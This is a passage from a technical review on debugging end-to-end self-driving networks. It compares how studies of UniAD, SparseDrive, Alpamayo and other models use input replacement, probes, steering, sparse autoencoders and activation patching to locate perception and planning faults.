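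Now suppose the factor drops to 0.8 at night. The code becomes 48, and the planner acts as if the vehicle were 53 metres away. In a modular stack, the interface specifies a distance in metres, so 48 is a perception error. In the network, the engineer could repair the first stage or train the planner to divide by 0.8 at night, and no specification determines which stage is wrong. Developers of modular stacks also sometimes tune a planner to perception's quirks, but they can look up what the message was supposed to contain.

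### What passes between UniAD's stages

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes the stages of UniAD. The network tracks other road users, draws a map of the road, forecasts motion and predicts occupancy (the area vehicles will cover over the next few seconds). A learned planner then combines features from these stages into six future positions, half a second apart. Finally, an optimiser moves the positions away from the predicted occupancy.

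An engineer can display the tracked objects, the forecasts and the road area, but the learned planner uses the internal features that produce them. The optimiser, however, uses the predicted occupancy directly, so the engineer can replace the prediction with the true occupancy and see where the optimiser moves the plan. The engineer can also compare the plan before and after optimisation to find out whether the planner or the optimiser steered the car into an obstacle.

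Information can also get lost just before the plan. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that UniAD's planning layers compress the whole scene into a single query, a list of numbers from which the network computes the trajectory. When trained with a new objective that scores possible speeds by several criteria, these layers reached a driving score of 40.50, while different planning layers with separate queries for each criterion reached 59.44. So UniAD's earlier stages may represent a stopped vehicle well and include it in the object list, while the planning layers still lack the detail they need to brake for it.

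Some designs produce the readable outputs alongside the plan instead of feeding them to the planner. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes PARA-Drive, which trains perception, prediction and planning in parallel and keeps only the planning part when the car drives. The branches share earlier layers, so learning to detect vehicles can still improve the features that the planner uses. But replacing the object list with the true one can't change the trajectory, because the list doesn't feed into the planner. A wrong list may result from poor shared features or from an error in the detection branch alone.

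### Removing and corrupting what the planner receives

An object list, even a correct one, doesn't show whether the planner used it, so a wrong entry may not have caused a crash. To find out what the planner depends on, researchers perturb the features it receives, much as attribution methods perturb camera images.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did this with SparseDrive, a network whose planning layers read the features of the 50 most confidently detected objects. They set one object's features to zero, reran only the planning layers and measured the relative change in the plan. They also gave each object a score for how much it could physically matter:

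*ρ* = *c* × max(*π*, *t*) × *w*

Here *c* is the detection confidence, *π* is the overlap between the object's expected path and the car's, *t* is higher when the two could collide sooner, and *w* is a weight for the type of object. A car directly ahead might score 0.9, and a parked car far to the side scores about 0.

SparseDrive mostly responded to the relevant objects. Across 81 frames with 4,016 detected objects, removing a relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one. This comparison is a little unfair because each frame had about 40 irrelevant objects, and the largest of 40 values is usually well above their average. Still, an engineer who assumed that the plan depended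 only on the vehicle ahead would sometimes be wrong.

When Guo and colleagues removed the objects that had a large influence but a low *ρ*, the average distance from the human driver's trajectory rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as evidence that open-loop error can't be used to detect whether a planner relies on the wrong things. But some of these objects may have been useful. For example, a row of parked cars shows where the road goes, even though it can't collide with a passing car.

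The method can also overlook relevant vehicles because it computes *ρ* from the network's own detections. If the network places a stopped vehicle three metres too far to the side, the vehicle counts as irrelevant. If the network misses the vehicle altogether, there is no detection to remove.

*CausalVAD* (2026) instead adds noise to the features of a small version of VAD, a network that represents road users and the road layout separately. At a medium noise level, corrupting the features of other road users raised the collision rate from 0.44% to 1.77%, while the trajectory error rose only from 0.74 to 0.84 metres. The same level of noise in the map features raised the error to 1.08 metres but left the collision rate almost unchanged at 0.49%. VAD's planner evidently uses both kinds of features, and for different purposes. But the noise may produce feature values that never occur in normal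 driving, so these results don't show how much harm VAD's ordinary perception errors do.

### Giving the planner the truth

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, came closer to the ideal substitutes of a modular stack. Their network, built at Baidu, had a planner that received learned bird's-eye-view features (codes arranged like a map seen from above). It also received true information from the CARLA simulator, including an obstacle list, a map and the state of the traffic lights. They then removed one input at a time and drove 32 short routes:

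| Input removed | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| True obstacle list | 94.86 |
| True map | 94.55 |
| True state of traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Learned bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 |
| Route | 20.64 |

The planner hardly used the obstacle list, even though the list was perfect. When Li and colleagues hid parts of the learned features, the car collided with obstacles more often, while the relevant true information was still available. Inserting a correct object list into this network would therefore not have reliably tested whether perception caused a collision. The car could still have crashed because the planner didn't use the list, and the engineer would have wrongly ruled out perception.

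The traffic-light input behaved much more like a message in a modular stack. When Li and colleagues changed a green light to red in this input, the car braked before the stop line. An engineer could therefore change this input to test whether a car ran a red light because of a wrong traffic-light state. The difference may be that the learned features contained enough information about obstacles but not about traffic lights. An engineer has to test each intermediate value separately, by changing it and checking whether the car responds.

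### Replacing the planner instead

UniAD's planner can't take a corrected object list as input, but a hand-written planner can use the list UniAD produces. To separate planning errors from perception errors, Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its learned planner with 16 textbook planners in turn. Each planner received the detected objects, the forecasts, the predicted occupancy and the road area, along with the car's own motion and a command such as "left". He tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives.

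In one scenario, which matches the example used throughout, a car stands still 20 metres ahead, and UniAD's planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds. The best textbook planner, which first searches for a drivable path and then optimises the trajectory, treats the detected car as an obstacle and passes it on the left. UniAD had therefore detected the car, which could not have been shown by an attribution map with nothing highlighted on the car. Across 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the textbook planner in 13.

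Across all 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. They divide as follows:

| Result with the best textbook planner | Runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the route | 31 | UniAD's readable outputs were good enough to avoid the crash |
| Also hits a car | 131 | The cause could be perception, planning or an unavoidable situation |
| Neither | 20 | The car avoided the collision but did not finish the route |

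Look attributes the 31 crashes in the first row to the planner. That is probably right for most of them, but "the same perception" here means the same network, whose outputs can differ between runs. Once the two planners drive differently, the cameras record different images and UniAD detects different things. The textbook planner also started more slowly, reaching 2.2 metres per second after one second compared with 3.5 for the other planner, which gave UniAD more time to detect obstacles. Look checked whether caution explained the overall improvement and found the largest gains where the two planners drove at similar speeds. That result is an average, so an engineer investigating one of the 31 crashes would still want to compare the object lists from both runs just before they diverged.

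For the 131 undecided runs, the next step is to give the textbook planner the simulator's true objects, which Look did not do. If the planner then avoided a crash, UniAD's readable outputs were too poor for it. If it still crashed, the engineer would have to suspect the textbook planner, or a situation that no planner could have handled. The textbook planner isn't an ideal substitute, and seven of the 16 scored below UniAD's own planner. In scenarios where another car steers at the self-driving car, even the best of them brought no improvement, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the manoeuvre.

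### Misforecasting or misplanning?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, sorted failures without replacing anything. They took recorded drives from nuScenes, changed one vehicle's path so that it cut in, tailgated or blocked the way, and rendered new camera videos. They kept only scenes in which the human driver's recorded trajectory still avoided collisions, so a safe response existed. UniAD's average collision rate rose from 0.29% on the original recordings to 3.95% on the new ones. Rendering the unchanged scenes the same way raised it only to 0.32%, so image quality explains little of the increase.

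They then looked at some of the failures of UniAD and SparseDrive by hand and found two common types. In misforecasting, the network predicts another vehicle's path wrongly and plans a path that leads to a collision. In one case, UniAD predicted that a car on its right would turn right, but the car overtook it. In misplanning, the forecast is reasonably accurate but the plan is still unsafe. For example, SparseDrive planned a left turn while forecasting that a car would overtake on the left.

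Xu and colleagues sorted the failures by comparing the displayed forecast, the plan and what the other vehicle did. They don't report how many failures were in each group, and the tests were open loop. The misplanning cases are the stronger evidence, since the network's own forecast contradicted its plan. But they also weaken the case for the other category, because if SparseDrive can plan a collision despite a correct forecast, it might have planned some of the collisions in that category even if its forecast had been correct.

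An engineer could test a case of misforecasting by running a textbook planner twice, first with UniAD's forecast for the other vehicle and then with the path that vehicle actually took. If only the second plan avoids the collision, the forecast was bad enough to mislead a planner that relied on it. This would not prove that it misled UniAD's own planner, which takes features as input rather than the displayed forecast. In SparseDrive, the engineer could remove the other vehicle's features and see whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the planner was ignoring that vehicle, and a better forecast alone would probably not have helped.

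### Written reasoning

Vision-language-action models take in images and text, and produce text and actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced one such model for driving, developed at NVIDIA. Before each trajectory, the model generates a short "chain of causation", for example that the car will slow down because the traffic light ahead is red.

This text is attractive for debugging because an engineer can search thousands of drives for a phrase and find a possible cause stated in terms that people can check. If a car hits a stopped vehicle after the network reported that no other road user needed attention, the engineer will suspect that the network missed the vehicle. If the network reported that the car would stop for the vehicle, the engineer will look for an error that arose between the text and the trajectory.

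In Alpamayo, a separate set of layers called the action expert produces the trajectory, starting from random noise. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that these layers read the language model's complete internal record, which covers the camera images, the car's past motion and the prompt as well as the text the model writes. A stopped vehicle can therefore affect the trajectory even if the text doesn't mention it, and the text can mention one that has no effect on the trajectory.

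Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, checked 150 pairs of reasoning text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, usually because they mentioned something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the trajectory. This left 74 of the 150 pairs, or about half, in which the text was reliable and matched the trajectory. They chose the scenes to cover many kinds of manoeuvre, so this share could be higher in everyday driving. Texts about keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes.

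Mismatches are a useful warning. Among the 100 reliable texts, the trajectory was unsafe in 27% of cases where it did not match the text and in 3% of cases where it did. An engineer could therefore check mismatches first, although most will be harmless.

A match doesn't show that the text influenced the trajectory, because both could follow independently from the images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text and letting the model continue from the edited version. In one type of edit, a decision to move left around a truck became a decision to move right. They measured how far the trajectory moved and subtracted the movement caused by a mere paraphrase:

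effect of meaning = change after the edit − change after the paraphrase

In the four models they tested, including Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectory much less than blanking the cameras did. They also removed objects named in the text from the camera images and ran the models again. They conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving.

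Blanking every camera is a drastic comparison, though, and a model may be right to ignore a false sentence. If the edited text says the road is clear but the images show a pedestrian, the trajectory should follow the images. The experiment shows that an engineer can't assume the text controls the trajectory, but it is weaker evidence about whether text that agrees with the scene influences it.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, report that on the benchmark VLADriveBench, reasoning causally shaped the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator, but not those of ORION, another driving model. The two results for Alpamayo 1.5 may be compatible, since reasoning can have a real effect that is small compared with that of the images. They also come from different tests, and small changes to each plan can add up when the car drives in a closed loop.

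*Alpamayo-R1* describes using reinforcement learning to encourage agreement between text and trajectory. Manalu and colleagues say that the R1 model they tested had not gone through this stage, but that Alpamayo 1.5 had. The 26 mismatches that Yu and colleagues found therefore occurred despite such training. A reward for agreement also has a weakness for debugging, because a model can earn it by writing a sentence that fits the trajectory, even if the sentence doesn't give the trajectory's actual cause.

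An engineer can test a model's stated reason for an action by removing the object it cites from the scene and running the model again. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this for every detected object in 210 images, using Alpamayo 1 and software that fills the gap with a plausible background. Removing a red traffic light moved the average trajectory by 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, which is a plausible difference. But when they repeated the experiment with different random numbers, fewer than 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. They used only the front camera and a single still image per scene, so the instability may be greater than in normal use. A single rerun is therefore not enough to confirm that the model braked for the reason it gave.

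### Designing a network that engineers can debug

Developers can make these tests easier in advance, most effectively by having the planner read only decoded outputs, as the textbook planners did with UniAD. An engineer can then insert the true objects and rerun the planner and, if the planner is hand-written, step through its code. However, the planner loses any information the decoder leaves out. In Look's tests, the textbook planner left the route more often in turns because UniAD's road map often missed the branch it needed.

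Even so, it scored 41.8 out of 100 on HUGSIM, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's learned planner and 44.9 for WA-JEPA, the best learned system tested on the same scenarios. Restricting the planner to readable outputs can therefore affect the score less than the choice of planner does, at least in this simulator, which doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane.

A less drastic option is to limit how much information the codes can carry. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) disputes the common assumption that more detailed intermediate representations improve planning. It reports that all-round perception works if the representation is otherwise limited. A smaller code gives an engineer fewer values to examine, but it can be just as hard to interpret.

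Other measures do not change the planner's design. If the software can store the features and rerun the planning layers separately, an engineer can remove hundreds of objects without processing the images again. Guo and colleagues completed their analysis of SparseDrive in minutes on one graphics card. Developers can also hide inputs at random during training, as Li and colleagues did, so that a missing input is not entirely new to the planner. But this also trains the planner to manage without each input, which may be one reason removing the obstacle list had so little effect.

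Readable outputs also take computing time. In a design like PARA-Drive, the detection branch does not affect the trajectory, so the developer can leave it out of the car and run it later on the recorded images. Written reasoning has to come before the trajectory, so it delays every decision. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes changes to the model's reasoning stage to remove the main bottleneck in its running time.

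Some of the strongest recent designs make the stages harder to separate. The network by Zhang and colleagues gathers information from the images again for every point of the trajectory, mainly from the places where the car might drive. On NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, it scored 90.2, compared with 84.0 for PARA-Drive and 83.4 for UniAD. An engineer would have to correct its perception at every step of the plan, because the parts of the images it uses next depend on the trajectory so far. The three networks differ in many other ways, so the gap of about seven points doesn't measure how much keeping perception and planning apart lowers the score. Measuring that would require training the same network twice, with a planner that reads the codes in one version and only the decoded outputs in the other.

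## Looking for the fault in the network's internal features

An end-to-end network can list a stopped vehicle correctly and still plan a trajectory into it, and some networks produce no object list. In both cases, the engineer has to look for the cause in the network's activations. Researchers have developed several tools for this, mostly for image classifiers and language models. Some need only a pass or fail result for each run, while others need labelled scenes or a similar run that went well. All of them require developer access, because the engineer has to record the activations while the network runs and, for some tools, overwrite them.

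### Scoring neurons by the runs in which they fire

Spectrum-based localisation fails on a network's code because every line runs every time, but many neurons do switch on and off. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, therefore applied its formulas to neurons. Their tool counts a neuron as active if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. It then computes the Tarantula score or one of two alternatives, such as Ochiai:

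Ochiai score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

As before, *F* is the number of failing runs, and *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing runs in which the neuron was active. The engineer needs to know the activations in each run and whether the run passed, but not what any neuron represents.

Suppose that an engineer has 1,000 short stretches of driving and that the car fails to brake in 40 of them. Two neurons might then score as follows (the numbers are invented):

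| | Active in failing stretches (of 40) | Active in passing stretches (of 960) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 30 | 96 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Tarantula ranks neuron B first because it rarely fires in passing stretches, while Ochiai ranks neuron A first because it fires in most of the failures. The formulas also disagree in practice. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, often flagged the same neurons, but Tarantula flagged different ones, especially in convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

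The main problem, whichever formula is used, is that a high score can draw attention to a part of the network that works. Neuron A might be a good detector of stopped vehicles. It would then get a high score because it fires in most of the failures, which all involve a stopped vehicle. Correct lines of code can get high scores for the same reason, but a programmer can read the line, see that it is correct, and move on to the next one.

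A network's output combines the effects of many neurons, so Eniser and colleagues did not expect to find a single defective one. Their tool returns a set of high-scoring neurons, which they regard as poorly trained. It then slightly changes images that the network had classified correctly so that these neurons fire more strongly, and the network misclassifies many of the changed images. This shows that the neurons can influence the output, but not that they caused the original failures. The tests also used small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, where each image has one right answer, whereas a driving network processes thousands of frames for each verdict on its driving.

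### Training a probe to read the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the scene from the activations of one layer. The simplest kind computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values that the probe learns, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The driving network itself stays as it is. The engineer needs recorded activations and a label for each recording. A simulator can supply labels, such as whether a vehicle is standing in the car's lane less than 60 metres ahead.

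A probe can help determine whether the network missed the stopped vehicle or detected it and planned as if it weren't there, a question that attribution maps left open. The engineer first checks that the probe works on new scenes and then applies it to the failed drive. If the probe gives a 0.95 probability of a stopped vehicle two seconds before the collision, the layer probably contained the information, and the engineer can move on to later layers. If it gives 0.05, the information may be missing, or the layer may hold it in a form that this probe cannot read.

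The probe may also have learned to detect something other than what it was trained to detect. If the car was usually slowing down in the training scenes with a stopped vehicle, the probe may detect only that the car is slowing down. The engineer can test for this with scenes in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle at full speed, or slows down on an empty road. Engineers also commonly train the same probe on random labels. If it predicts these well on new scenes too, something is wrong with the test.

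Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present in the network. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that a robot's decision may not depend on the information a probe finds. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) suggest that some navigation failures occur even though the model has encoded the information it needed.

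### Information that the decision ignores

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, found a case of this in four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their test was a simple grid world in which two agents hold levers that open gates for a third, the traveller. Whether an agent should let go of its lever depends on whether it has seen the traveller get through. Linear probes read the agent's belief about this from the models' activations with 78% to 94% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to chance when they were trained on random labels.

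The next step was to change the activations and see which answers changed. This technique is called steering:

*h* ← *h* + *α* × *s* × *u*

Here *u* is the direction in which the probe separates the two labels, *s* is how much the activations normally vary along it, and *α* was +10 or −10. If a model uses the belief to choose an action, pushing the activations one way and then the other should change the action.

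Majumdar and colleagues examined 144 scenes for one of the lever holders. In 15% to 41% of scenes, depending on the model, reversing the push changed the models' answers about what the agent had seen. It changed their answers about what the agent should do in 0% to 6% of scenes. Removing the direction from the activations and steering at other points in the input had no notable effect on the chosen action. None of 12 differently worded prompts made the models act on the belief.

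An engineer could run the same test on a driving network. If a probe detects the stopped vehicle but shifting the activations along the probe's direction has no effect on braking, the later layers probably don't use that direction. If the shift does make the car brake, the result is harder to interpret, because a shift of ten standard deviations takes the activations far outside their normal range, and that alone might cause the braking.

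The evidence from the grid world also has weaknesses. When the agent could not see the event, the models correctly answered the question about what it had seen in only 2% to 31% of cases. The direction that Majumdar and colleagues call belief may therefore partly represent whether the event happened, rather than whether the agent saw it. Their statistical analysis also does not rule out that steering improves the accuracy of the action answers by up to 18.7 percentage points, not far below the 22.9 points for the belief question. A driving network that produces trajectories may also connect its layers quite differently from a model that answers questions.

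### Predicting a failure from the activations

Probes can also help when a drive has thousands of frames but only one verdict. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that gives a failure score at every step of a robot arm's task. The probe has a memory, so it can respond to how the activations change over time. They used 3,180 recorded attempts by two robot control networks. A language model labeled the videos with when each failure began and what kind it was, such as a failed grasp.

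They trained the probe only on the steps before each failure, so that it would learn the signs of an approaching failure and not what a failed attempt looks like afterwards. They then measured how many failures it detected in time at false-alarm rates of up to 40%, and converted the results to a score from 0 to 100. Alarms unrelated to failure would score at most 20. The probe scored between 48 and 75 on tasks from its training data and between 26 and 48 on new tasks. On the new tasks, it beat the other tested methods in four of six settings. Its lowest score, 26, was for new tasks on a real robot.

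The activations of these networks therefore often contained some warning before the failure was visible. For a car, a sudden rise in such a score three seconds before a collision could show the engineer which frames to examine first. Neither the rise nor the probe's prediction of the failure type would identify the faulty part of the network, because a label like "failed grasp" or "failed to brake" describes what the robot or car did wrong.

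Finding unknown failures in a large collection of drives would be harder, because failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues give a lower bound for the share of alarms that are real:

share of real alarms ≥ *πβ* / (*πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*)

In this formula, *π* is the share of runs that fail, *β* is the minimum share of failures that the probe is guaranteed to detect in time, and *α* is the highest permitted rate of false alarms. Suppose *β* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.2. If half of a robot's attempts fail, at least 75% of alarms are real, but if one drive in 1,000 fails, the guaranteed share of real alarms drops to 0.3%.

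### Splitting activations into features

A probe can only find properties that someone thought to label, but researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for recurring patterns in the activations without labels. They developed this approach because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

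The autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations *x* as a list of features *z*, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*z* = TopK(*Ex*)

*x̂* = *Dz*

*E* and *D* are tables of learned numbers, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *E* and *D* to minimize the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Each column of *D* is the activation pattern that one feature represents. The developer needs activations from many scenes. To test what a feature does, the developer must also be able to put the rebuilt activations back into the network.

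People then have to name the features, usually by looking at the scenes in which a feature is most active and trying to work out what they have in common. If the top 20 scenes for a feature all show a lorry ahead in the rain, the feature could represent lorries, rain, spray on the windscreen or slow traffic. An engineer can use new scenes to find out which, but would have to do this for every feature that matters.

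The features also depend on the training data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) decided against autoencoders for robots, partly because the results vary with the exact dataset and robotics has too little data. They instead interpreted single neurons by the words each one makes more likely. Activating neurons associated with "fast" made a simulated robot arm move 28% farther on average than activating those associated with "slow". So an engineer can sometimes find an internal value with a predictable effect without training an autoencoder.

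In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. He attributes the confusing neurons of an older image network mainly to problems in its architecture and to weak analysis tools. In a network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He presents his claim as a working hypothesis, and his examples are image and language models. If it also holds for driving networks, engineers could avoid the errors that an autoencoder adds, though they would still have to find which neurons caused a failure.

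### Patching in activations from a run that went well

Activation patching applies counterfactual replacement inside a network. Nobody can supply a correct value for an activation, so the engineer copies one from a donor run, a similar run in which the network behaved well.

Suppose that a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle at night but brakes for it in the same scene by day. The network computes a braking score between 0 and 1, which is 0.9 in the daytime run and 0.1 at night (these numbers are invented too). The engineer proceeds as follows:

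1. Run the network on both versions of the scene and save the activations.
2. Run the night version again, but overwrite a chosen group of activations with their values from the daytime run.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual and read the new braking score.

If the score rises to 0.7, the patch has recovered 75% of the difference:

(patched score − failing score) / (passing score − failing score) = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

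How much this reveals depends on what the engineer replaced. Replacing the input images would recover 100%, because the network would then be processing the daytime scene. Replacing any complete layer would do the same in a network where each layer reads only the layer before it. A small patch is more informative. If replacing only layer 12's activations for the part of the image that contains the stopped vehicle restores braking, then the later layers can turn those daytime values into braking even when everything else comes from the night run.

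The fault could lie in layer 12 or earlier, or in later layers that misinterpret their output. Training could correct either set of layers, as with the network that represented distances at night as 0.8 times their true value. Patching locates a difference between the two runs that affects braking, but it doesn't show which weights are defective or why training produced them.

The engineer can also patch in the opposite direction, putting the night activations into the daytime run. If the braking score falls from 0.9 to about 0.3, the network depends on these activations in the daytime scene. If it stays at 0.9, other activations probably carry the same information.

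A poorly matched donor run can make the result misleading. If the car was travelling faster in the daytime run, the patch may transfer information about speed as well as the vehicle, and the network may brake harder because of the speed. A simulator can reduce this problem by changing only the lighting. The engineer should compare the two runs at a moment before the car brakes in either one, because afterwards its position will differ between them. A second donor run, with the same daylight but an empty road, provides a check. If patching from this run also raises the braking score, the effect comes from the daylight or the disruption of patching, not from the vehicle.

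### Suppressing three features in a trajectory scorer

In their study of driving networks, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced each feature with its average over many scenes instead of using donor runs. This method measures only how much a feature influences the output.

Motzkus and Bernhard worked mainly with GTRS, a network that scores a large set of candidate trajectories and selects the best. It has separate output layers, called heads, for criteria such as collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights and progress. They placed a sparse autoencoder directly before these heads, where the network has a separate list of activations for each candidate trajectory. The autoencoder had 256 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

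They then looked for the circuit, meaning the features that influence each head, in three steps:

1. They estimated the influence of every feature by multiplying the head's sensitivity to the feature by the feature's distance from its average. If the head's output rises by 0.2 for each unit of a feature, and the feature is at 3 when its average is 1, the estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4.
2. They took the features with the largest estimates, replaced each with its average and measured how much the head's output really changed.
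3. They kept only the connections whose effect exceeded a set fraction of the strongest effect on the same head.

The first step is quick because one backward pass through the network covers all features. Its results are approximate because a head's sensitivity to a feature may change as the feature changes, so the second step checks the most promising candidates.

Features that were active when a vehicle was directly ahead influenced all the heads, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the network learned a correlation, because a close vehicle ahead often means a junction. An engineer could test this in a simulator by placing a vehicle close ahead on a road without traffic lights and checking whether the output of the traffic-light head changes.

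Another result did not depend on knowing what each feature represents. Removing the rear camera's image from the input to iPAD, a second driving network, changed none of its features. The network had apparently learned to ignore that camera, which could explain a failure involving a vehicle approaching from behind.

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to correct GTRS. They chose a feature, number 177, that had a negative influence on several heads, and two others that were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and tested the network on NAVSIM:

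| Score (higher is better) | With autoencoder | After suppression | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Keeping enough time to a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Avoiding collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
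| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The car drove more cautiously and made less progress, but the overall score rose considerably and exceeded the 0.524 that GTRS achieved without an autoencoder.

The table starts from 0.496 because inserting the autoencoder had lowered the score by about 5%. The rebuilt activations captured 99.5% of the variance of the originals, so even a very small unexplained residue can affect how the car drives. The effect can also be positive: a larger autoencoder with 1,024 features raised the score to 0.552 with no features suppressed. Part of the improvement from 0.524 to 0.593 might therefore come from a disturbance to the scorer that happened to help, rather than from removing an error. Repeating the test with many random sets of three features set to zero would show how unusual the improvement is.

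Motzkus and Bernhard found that suppressing feature 177 helped, but they do not identify the concept it represents. This makes it hard to say what the network had learned wrongly or when the suppression might do harm. The autoencoder's position just before the heads also limits the diagnosis. If GTRS fails to detect a stopped vehicle in the camera images, the features for a vehicle ahead may stay inactive there, and the engineer still has to search all the earlier layers for the reason.

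### Separating the camera image from the other inputs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues studied a smaller network they had built. It takes in one front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It combines these into a list of 384 numbers, uses the list to propose 50 trajectories, and selects one. The team trained an autoencoder on this list and grouped the features that tended to be active in the same scenes.

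This produced four groups, one each for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. Gagvani and colleagues assigned each scene to its most active group and recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder had never received the instruction as a label.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction was one of the network's inputs. The network starts with the instruction and the car's past motion, then adds information from the image to the same list of numbers, so it would be surprising if the instruction were no longer readable there. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that 80% to 90% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been about 80% to 90% accurate.

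Gagvani and colleagues also tested how much the features depend on the image. They took 9,000 images and ran each with all three route instructions and with two histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car driving at about 6 metres per second. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source | Share of feature variance |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with other inputs | 18.5% |
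| Route instruction and past motion, without the image | 67.0% |

The stopped vehicle in the running example appears only in the image, so at most a third of this variation would interest an engineer looking for it. A stationary car and a moving one need very different plans, and a different choice of histories would have produced different percentages, so the low share doesn't mean that the network neglects the camera.

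To find features that respond to particular objects, the team used software to edit the images. It turned green traffic lights red, for example, or added stop signs and pedestrians, while the other inputs stayed the same. In one case, a red light strongly changed a few features, and the planned trajectory changed from driving on to stopping. In another scene, however, the software added a stop sign but also deleted parked cars, so any change in the features could have come from either edit.

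If a feature rises when a light turns red and helps make the car stop, raising it by hand should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues compared these two effects for the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Their directions agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.172. So an engineer who finds a feature that responds to stopped vehicles can't assume it makes the network brake.

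Some features did have a consistent effect. Raising the most effective braking feature increased braking in all 64 scenes in which the team tested it. But this feature belonged to the group for fast driving straight ahead. An engineer who named it after that group would hardly have expected it to make the car brake, because names taken from a feature's most typical scenes describe when it is active rather than how it affects the driving.

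The 50 proposed trajectories may be the most useful clue for debugging in this study, and anyone can read them without an autoencoder. When Gagvani and colleagues ranked them by how close they were to the human driver's trajectory, the one the network selected ranked 16.7th on average. The network had often proposed a better trajectory than the one it selected. If such a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle, the engineer can check whether any of the 50 trajectories would have stopped in time. If so, the scoring stage is the first place to look; otherwise, the problem arose earlier.

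The team then trained a small additional network to correct the scores, using the autoencoder's features as input. This reduced the average trajectory error by 3.44%, or roughly 5 cm, and improved the average rank from 16.7 to 15.6. Using the raw activations instead reduced the error by 2.74%, and learning a new encoding from scratch reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a second network to correct the scores, and the autoencoder's features contributed about another centimetre. These tests were open loop, so they don't show whether the corrected network would drive better.

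### How complete an explanation to expect

A full account of a failure would trace the stopped vehicle from the camera image through every layer to the missing brake command. Neither driving study attempts this, and laboratories with far larger interpretability teams have moved away from similar goals. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Its team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

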